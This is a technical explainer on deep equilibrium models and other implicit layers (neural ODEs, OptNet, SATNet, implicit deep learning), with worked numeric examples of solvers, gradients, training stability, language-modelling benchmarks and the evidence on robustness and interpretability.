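# Deep equilibrium models and other implicit layers: how they define outputs, and the evidence on robustness and interpretability

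## Deep equilibrium models: a network output found as a fixed point

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through layers. An ordinary, or explicit, layer computes its output with a fixed sequence of operations. It multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers (the weights), adds an offset, and applies a simple nonlinear function. For an implicit layer, the designer instead specifies a condition on the output, and a numerical method called a solver searches for an output that satisfies it. The condition may be that the output minimises some function, or that it is the end point of a trajectory defined by a differential equation. In a deep equilibrium model (DEQ), the output must be a fixed point, or equilibrium, of the layer, which means that one more pass through the layer leaves it unchanged.

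Implicit layers first drew attention because they save memory in training. Researchers have since claimed that they are also more robust to perturbed inputs than ordinary networks and easier to interpret. Both claims depend on how these layers compute and learn, and the simplest one to start with is the deep equilibrium model (DEQ).

### From a stack of layers to an equation

An ordinary deep network computes a first hidden state from the input x, a second from the first, and so on, with separate weights at every layer. A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) starts from a network that differs in two ways. Every layer has the same weights (weight tying), so the network applies a single function f repeatedly, and each application receives the original input as well as the current state (input injection).

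zₙ₊₁ = f(zₙ; x), starting from z₀ = 0

Injecting x at every iteration matters because a map that pulls all states together converges to the same point from any starting state. If x were only the starting state, the output would be the same for every input.

Weight tying looks like a severe restriction. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, the paper that introduced the DEQ, prove that it costs little in principle. Take any network with L layers and set up one long vector with a slot for each layer's activations. Then define a single layer that computes slot 2 from slot 1, slot 3 from slot 2 and so on, while x feeds slot 1. After L applications, every slot holds exactly what the original network would have computed there. The depth is the same and the width is the sum of the old widths. One more application changes nothing, so the activations of any ordinary network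 are already a fixed point of some tied layer. (Nobody builds DEQs this way. In practice the weight matrices are dense and training fills them in.)

Bai and colleagues ran trained weight-tied networks well past their usual depth and found that the states tended to converge. In TrellisNet, a convolutional network for sequences, the changes from layer to layer shrank toward zero. In weight-tied transformers, which use the attention mechanism of modern language models, the state usually oscillated around a fixed point without reaching it. This tendency motivates the DEQ, which skips the layers and solves z* = f(z*; x) for the fixed point directly. A small final layer then computes the prediction from z*.

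### An example with one number

In a simple example, the state z and the input x are single numbers and the layer is f(z; x) = max(0, 0.5z + x). With x = 1 and a start at z = 0, repeated application gives 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, which is a fixed point because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The remaining distance halves at every pass because the slope of f with respect to z is 0.5. A map that brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor is a contraction, and iterating it leads to the same fixed point from any start. The residual, f(z; x) − z, shows how far the iteration has progressed. It is 0.125 at z = 1.75 and zero at the fixed point.

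Training requires a further quantity: how much z* moves when the input or a weight changes. Here the answer is plain, because for positive x the fixed point is 2x and the slope is 2. Implicit differentiation reaches the same answer without a formula for z*. Differentiate both sides of z* = 0.5z* + x with respect to x:

dz*/dx = 0.5 × dz*/dx + 1, so dz*/dx = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2

This calculation does not use the iterates 0, 1, 1.5. Backpropagating through the iterations, as ordinary training does, would give slopes of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 after one, two and three passes, approaching 2. A one-step approximation takes less computation. It differentiates a single application of the layer at the fixed point and treats the incoming state as a constant. This gives a slope of 1, which has the right sign but is half the right size.

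Changing 0.5 to 0.9 moves the fixed point to 10 and raises the true slope to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while the one-step approximation still gives 1. Getting within 1% of the fixed point now takes 44 passes instead of 7. Much of the practical trouble with DEQs comes from similar slow convergence and gradient error in many dimensions.

### Finding the fixed point

Plain iteration is the simplest solver, but it is slow when the slope is close to 1 and can fail to converge when the slope is steeper. The function f(z) = 3 − 2z has a fixed point at 1, but iterating from 0 gives 3, −3, 9 and values increasingly far from 1. Bai and colleagues therefore treat the task as root-finding. They define g(z; x) = f(z; x) − z and look for the state at which g is zero. Newton's method would use the slope of g to estimate the root. For a network, that slope is a Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with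 respect to every entry of the state. The language model in Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, has a state of about 110,000 numbers for each text sequence, so its Jacobian has some 12 billion entries.

Broyden's method avoids the matrix by starting with a crude guess for the inverse slope of the residual g. After each step, it corrects the guess by comparing how far the state moved with how much g changed. In the example the guess is −1, so the first step goes from 0 to 1, just as plain iteration would. This move of 1 lowers g from 1 to 0.5, so the corrected inverse slope is 1 / (−0.5) = −2. The next step goes to 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, the exact answer. With thousands of dimensions, each correction improves the guess in only one direction, so the method needs more steps.

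The other common solver is Anderson acceleration. It keeps the last few states, finds weights (summing to 1) that make the weighted sum of their residuals as small as possible, and combines the layer's outputs at those states with the same weights to get the next state. For the states 0 and 1, with residuals 1 and 0.5, the weights −1 and 2 make the weighted sum zero, so the next state is −f(0) + 2f(1) = −1 + 3 = 2.

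Either solver stops when the residual falls below a tolerance or the number of steps reaches a cap. In the 2019 experiments, the tolerance for a sequence of T words was √T × 10⁻⁵ during training and a much looser √T × 10⁻² during inference, and a cap of about 30 steps was enough for competitive accuracy. An even looser tolerance made the predictions deteriorate quickly. The state a DEQ returns in practice is therefore always an approximation to z*, with an error that depends on the input and the chosen cap.

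### Learning through the fixed point

Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a loss ℓ, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. The derivation for a full network follows the one-number case. Write J for the Jacobian of f with respect to the state, taken at z*, and I for the identity matrix. Differentiating both sides of z* = f(z*; x) with respect to θ gives

dz*/dθ = J (dz*/dθ) + ∂f/∂θ

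(I − J) (dz*/dθ) = ∂f/∂θ

dℓ/dθ = (∂ℓ/∂z*) (I − J)⁻¹ (∂f/∂θ)

The factor (I − J)⁻¹ is the counterpart of 1/(1 − 0.5). Replacing θ with x in the formula gives how the loss responds to a change in the input, which an attacker needs to know.

The same kind of solver finds the row vector u = (∂ℓ/∂z*)(I − J)⁻¹ without computing the inverse, because u satisfies the linear fixed-point equation u = uJ + ∂ℓ/∂z*. Each step requires one product of a vector with J, which standard software computes without forming the matrix.

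Implicit differentiation saves memory because it needs only z*, the input and the layer, however many steps the solver took. Ordinary backpropagation goes through the layers in reverse order and must store every intermediate state until it reaches it. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that memory would likewise grow in proportion to K for a DEQ unrolled over K iterations. In the 2019 benchmarks, a medium-sized DEQ transformer used 2.7 GB, while a 16-layer Transformer-XL, a leading explicit language model of the time, used 8.5 GB. The largest saving in any comparison was 88%. The solvers also use some memory, since Broyden's method stores its corrections and Anderson acceleration stores past states. Bai and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the solvers still need this memory after training.

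The idea behind deep equilibrium models is much older than the name. In 1987, Luis Almeida and Fernando Pineda developed recurrent backpropagation, which trains networks with feedback loops by differentiating at the state where the network settles. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work and describe their own contributions as the use of an equilibrium in place of depth in general networks and the scale at which they made it work.

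Since ordinary networks profit from depth, one might expect a second DEQ on top of the first to help. In terms of expressive power, the range of functions a model can represent, it adds nothing. Put the two hidden states a and b side by side in one longer state, and update them together:

a ← f(a; x), b ← v(b; a)

When the joint state stops changing, a is the fixed point of the first DEQ and b is the fixed point of the second DEQ given a, so one wider DEQ can compute the same result as two stacked DEQs. The theorem covers what a model can represent but doesn't show which designs train well. Some of the best DEQ image classifiers do chain several equilibrium blocks, one for each image resolution.

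### Why training is slow and sometimes fails

The fixed point gets harder to find during training. The 2019 experiments showed the number of Broyden steps rising from one pass over the data to the next, and by the end of training a DEQ can need more than three times as many steps as at the start. In 2021, Bai and colleagues traced this to growth in the spectral radius of J, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which plays the same role here as 0.5 does in the example. Their intuition is that the model gradually comes to behave like a deeper network.

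A cap on the number of steps then makes the gradients noisy, because the solver stops further and further from z* and the gradient formula holds only at z*. Training frequently diverged when the cap was below 20 evaluations of the layer. Small design changes could also make training diverge. When Bai and colleagues moved layer normalisation, which keeps activations within a fixed range, away from the end of the block, the language model diverged after about 25,000 training steps.

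Their remedy, Jacobian regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss based on the sum of the squared entries of J. The square root of this sum is never smaller than the spectral radius. Computing the sum directly would require the full matrix, so they multiply J by a random vector and take the squared length of the result, which equals the sum on average. One random vector per training step was enough. The regularised language model was slightly less accurate, but it needed 12 to 14 evaluations of the layer instead of the original's 30. Its training took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as Transformer-XL's, down from 3.1 times. Bai and colleagues say that the penalty only alleviates the growing instability, and too strong a penalty hurts the predictions.

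The same paper reports a toy experiment in which a DEQ with 200 weights was trained to fit a curve, with and without the penalty. All versions learned almost the same function from x to z*, but with the penalty the layer was much flatter in the direction of z and the solver converged much faster. A method that speeds up convergence therefore need not make the output less sensitive to the input.

Another line of work attacks the cost of the backward pass. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, observe that the exact gradient took over 30 Broyden steps per update and ask whether training needs it. When J is a contraction, the inverse equals an infinite sum, the Neumann series:

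(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

The phantom gradient keeps only the first few terms of the series, which is equivalent to differentiating through a few extra damped iterations that start from the solver's answer. In the one-number example, one, two and three terms give 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Keeping only the first term, I, gives the one-step gradient. *JFB* (2021), short for Jacobian-free backpropagation, proposes replacing the backward solve entirely with this gradient.

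An approximate gradient is useful as long as a step along it still reduces the loss. Geng and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. If a matrix D stands in for the inverse, the direction is right whenever

‖D(I − J) − I‖ < 1/κ²

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of ∂f/∂θ, a measure of how unevenly the layer responds to changes in different weights. For the one-step gradient D is I, and the condition shrinks to ‖J‖ < 1/κ². That is a strict demand when κ is large. In their experiments the approximate and exact gradients nevertheless kept pointing in broadly similar directions throughout training. On the image collection ImageNet, phantom gradients made training 1.7 times faster and raised accuracy from 75.3% to 75.7%. On language the gain in speed came with worse predictions unless they added Jacobian regularisation as well.

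McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, get rid of the approximation by another route. Their solver carries two coupled states and can run backwards:

yₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)yₙ + βf(zₙ; x)

zₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)zₙ + βf(yₙ₊₁; x)

With β = 0.5 in the example, the first step from y = z = 0 gives y = 0.5 and then z = 0.5 × f(0.5) = 0.625. These two numbers are enough to recover the previous z, as (0.625 − 0.5 × f(0.5))/0.5 = 0, and then the previous y in the same way. The backward pass can therefore rebuild each intermediate state when needed instead of storing it, which keeps memory use constant, and apply ordinary backpropagation to the steps the solver actually took. Dividing by 1 − β magnifies rounding errors, so McCallum and colleagues do the additions and subtractions in 64-bit arithmetic.

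"Exact" here means exact for the finite computation, whether or not it came close to a fixed point. Training therefore no longer depends on having found z*, and a reversible DEQ that evaluates its layer 8 times is close to an ordinary weight-tied network of modest depth. The proof that the two states converge assumes that f is a contraction, which is not guaranteed for the transformer layer in the language model. Any argument about such a model's robustness or interpretability that assumes its output is a fixed point therefore requires checking the residual first.

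Consistency DEQs speed up inference but not the training of the original DEQ. In *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models*, Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026) record the states that a trained DEQ's Anderson solver passes through, then train a second network to map any of these states directly to the end point of the path. The second network can produce an output in one or two evaluations and improve it with a few more.

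In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sato (2026) still identifies long computing times and the lack of convergence guarantees as problems to solve. Sato proposes a redesigned image model that runs up to 4.75 times faster on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, with a minor loss in accuracy.

### Language modelling results, 2019 to 2026

DEQs for language have usually been tested on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia articles. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. The models have between 94 and 170 million weights. The results compare DEQs with explicit networks of similar size and can't be applied to the language models people use today.

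| Model | Weights (millions) | Evaluations of the layer | Perplexity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, 18 explicit layers | 110 | – | 23.6 | Bai and colleagues, 2019 |
| DEQ transformer, best result | 110 | – | 23.2 | Bai and colleagues, 2019 |
| DEQ transformer | 98 | 30 | 24.0 | Bai and colleagues, 2021 |
| The same, stopped early | 98 | 12 | 29.2 | Bai and colleagues, 2021 |
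| DEQ with Jacobian regularisation | 98 | 14 | 24.5 | Bai and colleagues, 2021 |
| Reversible DEQ | 94 | 8 | 23.4 | McCallum and colleagues |
| Reversible DEQ | 94 | 12 | 23.2 | McCallum and colleagues |
| Consistency DEQ | 170 | 1 | 47.9 | Lin and colleagues |
| Consistency DEQ | 170 | 8 | 26.4 | Lin and colleagues |

In 2019 the DEQ had slightly lower perplexity than the explicit network with the same number of weights, and it used 3.7 GB of memory rather than 9.0 GB. It was slower, however, and took 2.8 times as long to train and 1.8 times as long to run as an 18-layer transformer. A much larger Transformer-XL, with 257 million weights, had already reached a perplexity of 18.7, and Bai and colleagues did not train a DEQ of that size.

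The reversible DEQ of 2025 matches the 23.2 reached by the best DEQ of 2019, with 16 million fewer weights and a known number of evaluations, 12. McCallum and colleagues present 23.2 as a clear improvement on earlier DEQs, but the earlier figure in their comparison is 24.0. The lead over explicit networks also depends on the choice of baseline. They list the 18-layer Transformer-XL at 24.1, while the 2019 paper listed it at 23.6.

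Consistency DEQs do much better than ordinary DEQs on the same budget, since an ordinary DEQ cut off after 8 evaluations has a perplexity of 104. They compare less well with explicit networks. Lin and colleagues report that the consistency model takes 0.37 seconds per batch to reach a perplexity of 26.4, while a Transformer-XL with 165 million weights reaches 24.3 in 0.13 seconds. The case for DEQs as language models has rested on memory use and the number of weights, and seldom on speed.

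### The two claims

A network is robust on a given input if small changes to that input do not change its answer. A change usually counts as small if it stays within a limit on how much each pixel may change or on the total length of the change. Evidence about robustness comes from attacks and certificates. An attack searches for a change within the limit that alters the answer. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the loss and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the limit. A certificate is a proof that no change within the limit alters the answer on that input.

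Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly, an attack makes it misclassify 40 of them, and certificates prove 35 robust to every permitted change. Then the true share of robust images lies between 35% and 60%. The attack sets the upper bound, which a better attack might lower, and the certificates set the lower bound, which a sharper proof might raise. A failed attack does not prove that an image is robust. With DEQs, an attack may fail because it followed a poor gradient, since the gradient comes from a separate backward solve that bypasses the intermediate states. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) focuses on this problem.

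Interpretability, for an implicit layer, can mean that people can read the condition that defines the output or that they can read the states inside, and a layer can have one without the other. The condition z* = f(z*; x) is short, but f is a block of learned weights and is no more legible than any other layer. For a condition to be readable, its terms must mean something to a person, as a budget or a physical law does. The fixed point is a property of the model, but the states computed on the way to it depend partly on the solver. Broyden's method and Anderson acceleration can pass through different intermediate states and finish at the same z*, so an explanation based on those states may be an explanation of the solver.

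The attraction of a DEQ's fixed point protects against disturbances of the state z, but not necessarily against changes to the input x. A fixed point that the solver reaches by iteration is a local attractor, meaning that nearby states flow back to it, and Yang and colleagues recount that people therefore expected DEQs to be stable under small perturbations of the input. In the one-number example, if the state is pushed from 2 to 2.4, the next passes bring it to 2.2, then 2.1, and back towards 2. But an attacker changes x, which input injection feeds into every pass. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 moves the fixed point itself to 2.2, and the iteration settles there just as reliably as before. With a slope of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same change moves the fixed point from 10 to 11. In general, how far the answer moves when the input changes depends on (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x, which can be large even where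 the attraction is strong enough for the solver to converge. Ordinarily trained DEQs did turn out to be easy to attack, as Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* and *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) confirms in its review of later work.

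## Neural ODEs, optimisation layers and the general implicit model

Neural ODEs define their output as the solution to a differential equation, and optimisation layers as the solution to a minimisation problem. They need different solvers from DEQs, but most compute gradients similarly, by differentiating the condition that defines the output instead of the solver's steps.

### Neural ODEs

A residual network, a common explicit design, computes each hidden state by adding a correction to the one before, zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + f(zₙ). Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, consider what happens as the layers become more numerous and the corrections smaller. In the limit, the state changes continuously, at a rate given by a network f with weights θ:

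dz/dt = f(z, t; θ), starting from z(0) = x

The output is z(T), the state at a time T that the designer sets in advance.

If f(z) = −0.5z and T = 2, the state decays from x to e⁻¹x, or about 0.368x. Euler's method, the simplest solver, multiplies the current rate by a step length and adds the result to the state. Two steps of length 1 give 0.25x, four steps of length 0.5 give 0.316x, and twenty steps of length 0.1 give 0.358x. Modern solvers estimate the error and adjust the step length to meet a tolerance, so the number of evaluations of f depends on the input. This number also rose during training in Chen and colleagues' experiments, as it does in DEQs.

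The output of a neural ODE is generally not a rest point, a state where the rate of change is zero. In the example, the only rest point is 0, whatever the input, so running the system until it settled would lose all information about x. A DEQ needs input injection to avoid the same problem.

A neural ODE stops at a set time T, and its output z(T) exists and is unique if f is continuous in time and its slopes with respect to z are bounded. These conditions hold for finite weights and the usual activation functions. A DEQ has no such guarantee. For example, f(z) = z + 1 has no fixed point, while dz/dt = z + 1 has exactly one solution from each starting state. Uniqueness also means that two trajectories never meet, so different inputs always end in different states. In one dimension, trajectories must therefore keep their order, so no neural ODE with a single number as its state can send 1 to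 −1 and −1 to 1. Winston and Kolter (2020) note in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* that training can still be unstable because the learned equations can become severely ill-posed.

To obtain gradients, Chen and colleagues use the adjoint method from control theory. The adjoint a(t) is the slope of the loss with respect to the state at time t. At the end time T it comes directly from the loss. A second differential equation then carries it backwards, and an integral along the way collects the gradient for the weights:

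da/dt = −a ∂f/∂z

dℓ/dθ = ∫ a(t) (∂f/∂θ) dt, taken from 0 to T

In the example, let the loss be the output itself, so that a(2) = 1. The equation becomes da/dt = 0.5a, and solving it backwards from t = 2 to t = 0 shrinks a from 1 to 0.368, which is the derivative of the output 0.368x with respect to x. For the weight θ = −0.5 in f(z) = θz, the integrand is a(t)z(t), which equals 0.368x at every t. Its integral from t = 0 to t = 2 is 0.736x, which matches the derivative of x·e^(2θ) with respect to θ.

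Computing the gradient of a DEQ requires only the fixed point, but the adjoint method requires z(t) along the whole trajectory. Chen and colleagues avoid storing the trajectory by solving the original equation backwards from z(T), alongside the adjoint, so memory use stays constant however many steps the solver takes. The reconstructed path can drift from the original, because decay becomes growth when the equation is solved in reverse. In the example, an error in z(2) is 2.7 times as large when the solver gets back to t = 0. With T = 20 the factor would be about 22,000. Chen and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in practice, and they suggest storing a few intermediate states in cases where it is.

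Their neural ODE replaced the six blocks of a residual network with one ODE solver. Its error on the MNIST handwritten digits was 0.42%, against 0.41% for the residual network. The backward pass needed about 0.8 times as many evaluations as the forward pass. Earlier versions of the paper gave a ratio of about one half, until Vanni and colleagues found in 2026 that a logging bug had produced that figure.

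### Liquid time-constant networks

A state that exists at every moment suits measurements that arrive at irregular intervals. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, propose a neural ODE for such time series, loosely modelled on the neurons of small animals. The input x(t) acts on the state throughout, and each neuron follows

dz/dt = −(1/τ + f) z + f A

τ and A are learned numbers, and f is a small network that depends on the state and the input. Because f appears twice, the input affects both the level the neuron approaches and how fast it approaches it. The speed is usually expressed as a time constant, the time it takes the remaining distance to fall to about 37% of its initial value, which here is τ/(1 + τf). With τ = 1 and A = 2, an input that makes f equal to 1 moves the neuron towards 1 with a time constant of 0.5. If f is 3, the neuron moves towards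 1.5 with a time constant of 0.25.

Standard solvers need very many small steps here because the equations are stiff, which means that some parts of the state change much faster than others. Hasani and colleagues therefore use a step that takes the new value of z wherever z enters the equation linearly:

z_new = (z + Δt f A) / (1 + Δt (1/τ + f))

With f = 1, a step length Δt of 1 and a starting value of 0, this gives 0.67, 0.89 and 0.96 in the first three steps, and later values approach 1. Euler's method with the same step length would alternate between 0 and 2 forever.

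Hasani and colleagues prove that the state of each neuron stays within a range set by 0 and the values of A, however large the input is. This rules out exploding outputs but doesn't limit sensitivity within the range. If f switches sharply between low and high values, a small change in the input can still move the state from one end of its range to the other.

"Liquid Time-constant Networks" avoids the adjoint method because that method makes errors when reconstructing the trajectory. The paper instead stores the solver's steps and backpropagates through them, which takes a lot of memory. So although a liquid network is defined implicitly, it is trained like an ordinary recurrent network.

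Hasani and colleagues claim that liquid networks are more expressive than other neural ODEs, based partly on the length of the paths that hidden states trace in randomly initialised networks. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, a survey by Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), ranks them below general neural ODEs. Path length does not measure the range of functions a network can represent, and the survey is right about that range, since the liquid equation is one particular choice of a neural ODE's right-hand side.

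According to Razzaq and colleagues, a later version of the liquid network, called the closed-form continuous-time network, matches the original's accuracy with much less computation. It replaces the solver with a formula that approximates the solution, which makes it an explicit layer. Results for the original liquid networks may therefore not apply to their successors, including the "liquid foundation models" with up to 8.3 billion weights.

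### Optimisation layers

The layer that Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, introduced outputs the solution of a quadratic programme:

minimise ½zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

The matrices and vectors Q, q, A, b, G and h can be learned weights or depend on the previous layer's output. For example, a layer with a single variable z could minimise z²/2 − xz subject to z ≤ 1, where x comes from the previous layer. Without the constraint, the minimum is at z = x, so the layer outputs min(x, 1).

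The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe this answer without reference to any solver. They use an extra number λ, the multiplier, which measures how hard the limit is holding the solution back. For the example they are

z − x + λ = 0

λ(z − 1) = 0, with z ≤ 1 and λ ≥ 0

By the second line, either the multiplier is zero or the solution sits at the limit. If x = 0.4, then λ = 0 and z = 0.4. If x = 3, then z = 1 and λ = 2. Differentiating both lines gives the gradient:

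dz + dλ = dx

λ dz + (z − 1) dλ = 0

When x is below the limit, λ is zero and z − 1 is not, so dλ = 0 and dz = dx, and the slope is 1. When x is above the limit, z − 1 is zero and λ is not, so dz = 0 and the slope is 0. At x = 1, λ and z − 1 are both zero, so the second equation does not constrain dz or dλ, and the derivative does not exist.

The full programme works the same way, with one multiplier per constraint and a larger system of linear equations. Amos and Kolter solve it with an interior-point method, which approaches the solution from inside the permitted region and factorises a matrix at every step. The backward pass reuses the last factorisation, so the gradient takes almost no extra computation. If Q is positive definite (zᵀQz > 0 for every nonzero z) and the equality constraints are independent, the derivative exists everywhere except on a set of measure zero, like the single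 point x = 1 in the example.

The forward pass takes most of the computation. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, and Amos and Kolter put the practical limit below 1,000 dimensions. Their solver solved a batch of 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 constraints, in 0.18 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 4.7 seconds.

Some ordinary layers are already optimisation layers. The output of a ReLU layer, max(0, Wx + b), is the point closest to Wx + b among all points without negative entries, and finding that point is a quadratic programme. But Amos and Kolter prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer would need exponentially many units to approximate some OptNet layers. This result depends on allowing only one hidden layer, because a ReLU network with two hidden layers and a few units can exactly compute their example, the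 largest of three linear functions.

OptNet requires the user to write the problem in a fixed matrix form. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to a large class of convex problems, which users can write in ordinary notation. The software translates the problem into a cone programme, a standard form with a linear objective and constraints that keep certain combinations of variables inside a cone. A solver finds the solution, and a last step extracts the variables the user asked for. The rules for writing problems ensure that the steps before and after the solver are linear apart from a constant offset, so they are easy to differentiate. The gradient of the solver step comes from the cone programme's optimality conditions.

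One of their example problems, cut down to a single variable, is to minimise |z − x| + w|z| subject to z ≥ 0. The software adds variables t₁ ≥ |z − x| and t₂ ≥ |z| and minimises t₁ + w t₂. Let x = 3. If w is below 1, the best z is 3, and if w is above 1, it is 0. At w = 1 every z from 0 to 3 is equally good, which violates Agrawal and colleagues' assumption of a unique solution. The slope of the output with respect to w is zero on both sides, and yet the output jumps from 3 to 0 as w passes 1. A zero gradient is therefore no evidence that small changes are harmless. (An OptNet layer whose Q is positive definite can't jump in this way when only q changes.)

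Where the derivative does not exist, the linear system used to compute it may have no unique solution. The software then returns a least-squares solution, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as a heuristic. Training can usually still work with the resulting gradient, but an attack that relies on it may go in the wrong direction.

### SATNet

Logic puzzles involve choices between true and false, which can't be differentiated. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) makes such a problem differentiable by relaxing it to allow values between true and false. It starts from maximum satisfiability (MAXSAT), the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that as many clauses as possible hold. A clause is a statement such as "not a, or b".

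In the relaxed problem, each variable i becomes a vector vᵢ of length 1, and one more unit vector marks the direction "true". A vector that points in this direction stands for true, one that points the opposite way stands for false, and those in between stand for probabilities. The layer then solves

minimise ⟨SᵀS, VᵀV⟩ subject to every column of V having length 1

The columns of V are the vectors, and the matrix S has one row per clause. The entries of S are the weights adjusted in training, and they represent how each variable enters each clause. The angled brackets denote multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing the products.

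For the single clause "not a, or b", with input a and output b, the function to minimise is, up to a constant factor, the squared length of v_b − v_a − v_true. If a is true, v_a equals v_true and the best v_b is also v_true, so b is true. If a has probability 0.5, v_a is at a right angle to v_true. The best v_b is then halfway between v_a and v_true, which gives b a probability of 0.75. b's probability rises half as much as a's, so there is a gradient to learn from. If a is certainly false, the clause holds whatever b is, and every v_b is equally good.

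With many variables, the solver updates one output vector at a time, pointing it in the direction that minimises the function while the others stay fixed, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the vectors have more than √(2n) dimensions for n variables, the procedure converges to the global minimum of the relaxed problem. The gradient comes from differentiating the conditions that hold at that minimum, and a similar vector-by-vector procedure solves the resulting linear system. Wang and colleagues trained the layer to solve Sudoku puzzles from examples alone, but the entries of S are real numbers and need not form clauses that a person could read.

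### One equation for ordinary and implicit networks

El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, write a whole network as two equations. In their notation, u is the input, x is the hidden state and y is the output:

x = φ(Ax + Bu)

y = Cx + Du

The function φ is the nonlinearity, and A, B, C and D contain all the weights. A describes how hidden units affect one another, and the other matrices connect them to the input and the output. The one-number DEQ from the previous section has A = 0.5 and B = 1.

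The first equation may have no solution or more than one. With A = 2 and a ReLU, x = max(0, 2x + 1) has no solution, while x = max(0, 2x − 1) has two, 0 and 1. A model is well-posed if it has exactly one solution for every input. A sufficient condition is a limit on the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of A, which measures how strongly the hidden units feed back on one another. Chaining well-posed models always gives a well-posed model, but connecting them in a loop may not. For example, the units x₁ = max(0, 2x₂ + u) and x₂ = max(0, x₁) are each well-posed alone, but together they give x₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + u), which has no solution when u = 1 and two when u = −1.

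If φ has slopes Φ at the solution, implicit differentiation gives the slope of the output with respect to the input:

dy/du = C (I − ΦA)⁻¹ ΦB + D

An ordinary feedforward network fits the same equations if its layers share one long state vector, as in the construction by Bai and colleagues. Take a network with two hidden layers, x₁ = φ(W₀u) and x₂ = φ(W₁x₁), and the output y = W₂x₂. Put the later layer on top, so that x = (x₂, x₁). The matrices, with rows separated by semicolons, are

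A = [0, W₁; 0, 0]

B = [0; W₀]

C = [W₂, 0]

D = 0

A is strictly upper triangular, with all its nonzero entries above the diagonal, because information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Such a model is well-posed however large its weights are. With W₀ = 2, W₁ = 0.5, W₂ = 3, a ReLU and u = 1, iterating from (0, 0) gives (0, 2) and then (1, 2), where it stays. The two iterations correspond to the network's two layers, and the output is 3.

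The gradient formula also reduces to the product that ordinary backpropagation computes. Because (ΦA)² is zero, the inverse (I − ΦA)⁻¹ is exactly I + ΦA, so the slope becomes W₂Φ₂W₁Φ₁W₀, where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the slopes at the two layers.

El Ghaoui and colleagues show that residual, convolutional and recurrent networks also fit the equations. Ordinary networks are therefore special cases of the implicit model, with the same outputs on every input, including adversarial ones, so the implicit form alone cannot give an advantage over them. Any advantage must come from something more specific, such as a limit on the weights, a particular way of training, or constraints with a known meaning.

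The same is true of interpretability, since the matrices still contain all of the network's weights. But the common notation allows one analysis to cover both kinds of network. For instance, El Ghaoui and colleagues derive a matrix that bounds how much each output can change when each input changes, and they compute it for an ordinary three-layer network.

### Where the types coincide

A minimiser is often also a fixed point. In the example with the limit z ≤ 1, take a small step downhill from z and cut the result off at 1. The minimiser is the only state that this operation leaves unchanged:

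z = min(1, z − α(z − x)), for any step length α above 0

A layer that repeats this operation until its output stops changing is a DEQ. The same construction works for other convex problems with a smooth objective and simple constraints.

A DEQ's fixed point is also a rest point of the differential equation dz/dt = f(z; x) − z, because the state stops moving exactly where f(z; x) = z. For the layer max(0, 0.5z + x) with x = 1 and a start at z = 0, the state at time t is 2(1 − e^(−t/2)). It is 0.79 at t = 1, which is what a neural ODE with T = 1 would output, and 1.99 at t = 10, close to the DEQ's output of 2.

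The differential equation dz/dt = f(z) − z can converge to a fixed point of f even when plain iteration does not. For example, iterating f(z) = 3 − 2z moves away from the fixed point at 1, but dz/dt = 3 − 3z converges to 1 from any starting point. Euler steps of length 0.5 starting at 0 give 1.5, 0.75 and 1.125, and continue to converge to 1. A step of length 1 is the same as plain iteration. Winston and Kolter use a closely related damped iteration as one of the solvers for their monotone DEQ (monDEQ).

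The monDEQ layer solves z = σ(Wz + Ux + b) for z, where σ is the activation function. A monotonicity condition on W requires the symmetric matrix I − ½(W + Wᵀ) to have only positive eigenvalues. When z is a single number, this means W < 1, so the slope of −2 in the last example is allowed. Winston and Kolter prove that the layer's fixed points are exactly the solutions of a monotone inclusion. With a ReLU, the inclusion requires that for each unit i, either zᵢ is positive and rᵢ is zero, or zᵢ is zero and rᵢ is at least zero, where r = z − Wz − Ux − b.

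Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, add a differential equation for the same state, under a somewhat weaker condition:

dv/dt = −v + Wσ(v) + Ux + b

The system is provably contracting, meaning that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially fast. All trajectories therefore converge to one rest point v*, and σ(v*) is the state of the DEQ.

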